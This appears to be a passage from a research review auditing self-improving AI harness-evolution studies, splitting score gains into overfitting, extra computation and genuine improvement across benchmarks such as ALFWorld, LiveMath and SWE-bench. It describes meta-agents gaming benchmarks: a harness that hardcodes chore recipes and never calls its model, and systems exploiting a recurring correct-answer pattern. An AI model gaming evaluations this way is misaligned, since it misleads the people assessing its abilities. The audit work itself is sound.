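The measured gain, S(Ĥ) − S(H₀), is the sum of three parts. T is the part that extra computation alone can reproduce, O is the part due to overfitting, and G is the remainder. An AI agent searches for shortcuts and proposes a way to match the computation, and a person reviews both the search results and the proposal.

In one reported result, Meta-Harness used Opus 4.8 as the meta-agent to evolve a harness for the small model Qwen3-4B on 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The score rose by 27.1 points, or 13 tasks.

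- The new harness warned the model about any patch that added 12 or more lines, because successful fixes in the search set were usually short. Disabling this rule cost three tasks, so O is 6.3 points, or 23% of the gain.
- It also made 1.44 times as many model calls. The initial harness solved three more tasks when it had three attempts at each instead of two, so T is also 6.3 points, or 23%.
- The other seven tasks make up G, which is 14.6 points, or 54%. Some of this came from a message telling the model when an editing command had changed nothing, which would be useful on any software project.

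Ding and colleagues examined 25 combinations of three improvement systems, 11 task-agent models and four benchmarks. The search-set gain was statistically significant in 21 of them. Across those 21, overfitting explained an average of 54% of the gain and test-time scaling 14%, leaving 32% that neither explained. These averages differ greatly between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Results | Overfitting | Test-time scaling | Remainder |
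|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, simulated chores | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath, multiple-choice math | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE, creative associations | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software issues | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 results, so the 54% figure reflects the choice of benchmarks as much as it reflects self-improvement. Weighting the four benchmarks equally would lower the overfitting share to 44% and raise the test-time scaling share to 22%.

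The split is also approximate because the audit can miss shortcuts, so O is a minimum and G is a maximum. On SWE-bench, two harnesses whose entire gain was counted under G did worse than the initial harness on held-out tasks. There is also an error in the other direction when extra attempts count as a success if any one of them passes, because T then includes help from the answer key that an agent wouldn't have in ordinary use.

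### Shortcuts that held-out tasks can miss

In the most extreme case, the evolved harness never called its model. Opus 4.8 was improving an agent built on a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to do household chores in ALFWorld. During the search, the harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503. The final version listed where 47 kinds of object are usually found and gave fixed steps for each type of chore, such as taking an object to the microwave to heat it. It completed every search task and 93.3% of the held-out tasks, because the same rules govern both sets.

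This program makes no model calls and might be useful in a household that always matched the simulator. It shows that Opus 4.8 is good at writing programs for a benchmark that its training data probably covered, but not that the small model got better at chores, because the program doesn't use the small model. *HarnessX* reported a 44-point gain on the same benchmark, with Opus 4.6 writing a harness for a larger Qwen model, and that gain may come partly from similar recipes.

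LiveMath has a different flaw. Of its 35 search questions, 21 include an option stating that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. That option is the right answer all 21 times, so an agent that always chose it would score 60% on the search questions without doing any mathematics. All three improvement systems found the pattern. One wrote it as code, another as a skill, and the third as an instruction in the prompt. The pattern also appears in the test questions. With its evolved harness, Qwen3.5-0.8B correctly answered all 53 test questions that include such an option, but only 22 of the 71 that don't.

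Held-out tasks are therefore necessary but may not be sufficient. They expose an edit that names particular questions used in the search, but not one that exploits a pattern found throughout the benchmark because the same people or programs wrote all of it. Choosing versions by their score on a separate validation set doesn't solve the problem. When Ding and colleagues tried this with Meta-Harness, the held-out score rose in 10 of 16 cases and fell in the other 6.

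### Claude Opus 4.8 improving itself

Three of the 25 combinations used Opus 4.8 as both meta-agent and task agent, in Agentic Harness Engineering. On LiveMath, the score rose by 48.6 points, all from the recurring answer. On CREATE, which rewards a long and varied list of good answers, the score rose by 6.9 points on the benchmark's own scale, and extra computation alone reproduced 5.1 of those points. On SWE-bench Verified, the score did not rise significantly.

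By this measure, Opus 4.8 hardly improved itself. But it nearly doubled its score on ARC-AGI-3 by editing its own harness, so the poor results don't show that it can't improve itself. On LiveMath, there was an easier way to raise the score than getting better at mathematics, and on SWE-bench the model may already have been close to the best it could do with any harness.

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, also used Opus 4.8 in both roles, but restricted the edits. Their system limits how many changes one candidate can combine and rejects edits that refer to particular tasks or answers. If an edit makes the agent cost more to run, it must raise the score enough to justify the cost. The system also considers deleting parts of the harness that haven't helped. They evolved harnesses on 120 legal tasks, then tested them on 40 new legal tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional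 work.

| Harness | Legal tasks used in the search | New legal tasks | Other benchmarks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| *HarnessX* | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| *RRSI* | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

The three earlier systems kept a gain of about two points on new legal tasks but almost none on the other benchmarks. *RRSI* gained the least on the search tasks and by far the most on the other benchmarks. Without its restrictions, its search score rose to 92.8 and its average on the other benchmarks fell to 40.3.

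This is good evidence that a model can make lasting improvements to its own harness, but some of the gain may come from using more computation. The *RRSI* harness used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.56 million for the initial one, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of the gain from evolution. They did not test the initial harness with the larger token budget.

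### The case for harness evolution

The software results are the strongest counterevidence to the audits. SWE-bench tasks come from many real projects, so a harness can't do well by memorizing one procedure, and about 90% of the gain there remained after checks for shortcuts and extra computation. On tasks with better defenses against shortcuts, a loop may have few ways to raise its score other than improving the design.

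A matched budget can also be unfair to a harness that many people will use, because a loop's search is a one-time cost, whereas parallel sampling requires extra attempts on every new task. Suppose an attempt costs 50 cents and a search costs $500. Making five attempts costs $2 more per task than running an evolved harness once, so if both reach the same accuracy, the search recovers its cost after 250 tasks. Wang and colleagues in effect charged the whole search to 89 tasks. The objection would be stronger if their evolved harnesses had helped on new tasks, because a harness that doesn't help isn't worth reusing.

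*MESH-Harness* produced harnesses that cost 44% less to run than those from Meta-Harness, and they kept a lead of 4.4 to 5.7 points when reused with four different models without further search. Because these harnesses cost less to run, more computation per task can't easily explain their lead.

Five rounds may also be too few. Meta-Harness typically runs for 20, and the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave two meta-agents 10, 15 and 20 rounds, with more time and steps to match, and both did better with each increase. In the full test, nine models each improved the same agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and began with little more than a command line. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the agent's score on 448 held-out tasks from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 that human-built harnesses scored. In a smaller test, GLM-5.2 raised the score of an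 agent that also ran on GLM-5.2 from 38.0 to 48.4.

These gains are too large to dismiss as luck, but they were measured under favorable conditions. Huang and colleagues chose tasks because better harnesses had scored higher on them. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from web research, where its score rose by 32.8 points after the model added tools for searching and reading web pages. Its score on office tasks rose by only 3.2 points. The researchers ran each model once and did not compare the results with an initial agent given the same amount of computation.

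More rounds don't always help, either. When Wang and colleagues repeated their tests with Opus 4.6 and ten attempts per task instead of five, the evolved harness scored 63.0% on the held-out tasks and the initial one scored 63.3%. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) tested whether leading models could improve over repeated rounds at chess, Go, Hex and NetHack. Some made large and sustained gains in held-out play, while others stayed near their starting level or got worse. The less successful ones often failed to reuse notes and tools they had made. A short test can therefore underestimate one agent and accurately measure another.

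### Which earlier results would survive

Most published studies haven't done all of these checks. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, posted by mid-October 2026, that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. They found that 60% tested the result on tasks not used to choose it, 37% gave the comparison system the same budget, and 22% repeated the whole loop and tested each outcome. An AI system did much of the classification. In a random sample that people checked, the shares for new tasks and repeated loops were lower, at 45% and 14%.

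Among systems with a separate meta-agent, AIDE² has the strongest evidence of real improvement, because it fixed the budget and graded its agents on hidden data. Some of its largest gains came in weather forecasting, where the evolved agents found nearly the same improvement in every run. Srikanth and colleagues report that the initial agent and the human-built one each came close to it in at most one run. Meta-Harness's gain in text classification would probably hold up under stricter testing, since part of it carried over to new datasets, but its 1.7-point gain on TerminalBench probably wouldn't.

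*Agentic Harness Engineering* reported a gain on TerminalBench with GPT-5.4 in every role. Wang and colleagues came close to retesting this result when they ran a shorter version of the system with the same model, and the score on new tasks was 72.1% both before and after the run. *Self-Harness* had no independent test, but one would probably confirm its largest gains.

Part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain is probably real, because its score also rose on exercises outside the search. The agent that edited its own weights gained less, but the evidence for its gain is stronger. It improved on held-out tasks and wasted fewer steps, so extra computation is an unlikely explanation.

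These checks test whether the final agent is better, not whether a self-editing agent is a better editor than a separate one. Shortcuts can distort that second comparison. On LiveMath, the editor that spotted the recurring option first would have looked like the most skilled improver. Unequal spending can also distort the comparison. The Darwin Gödel Machine's self-editing run on SWE-bench cost more than twice as much as the run with a frozen editor.

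Chen and colleagues found that four of the 26 studies in the audit that claimed a better improver had compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point and with equal budgets. Two of the four were STOP and MetaRSI. The audit did not count the transfer test in *Hyperagents* because it transferred the task agent along with the meta-agent. The November revision of *Hyperagents* adds a test that transfers only the meta-agent, which answers that objection.
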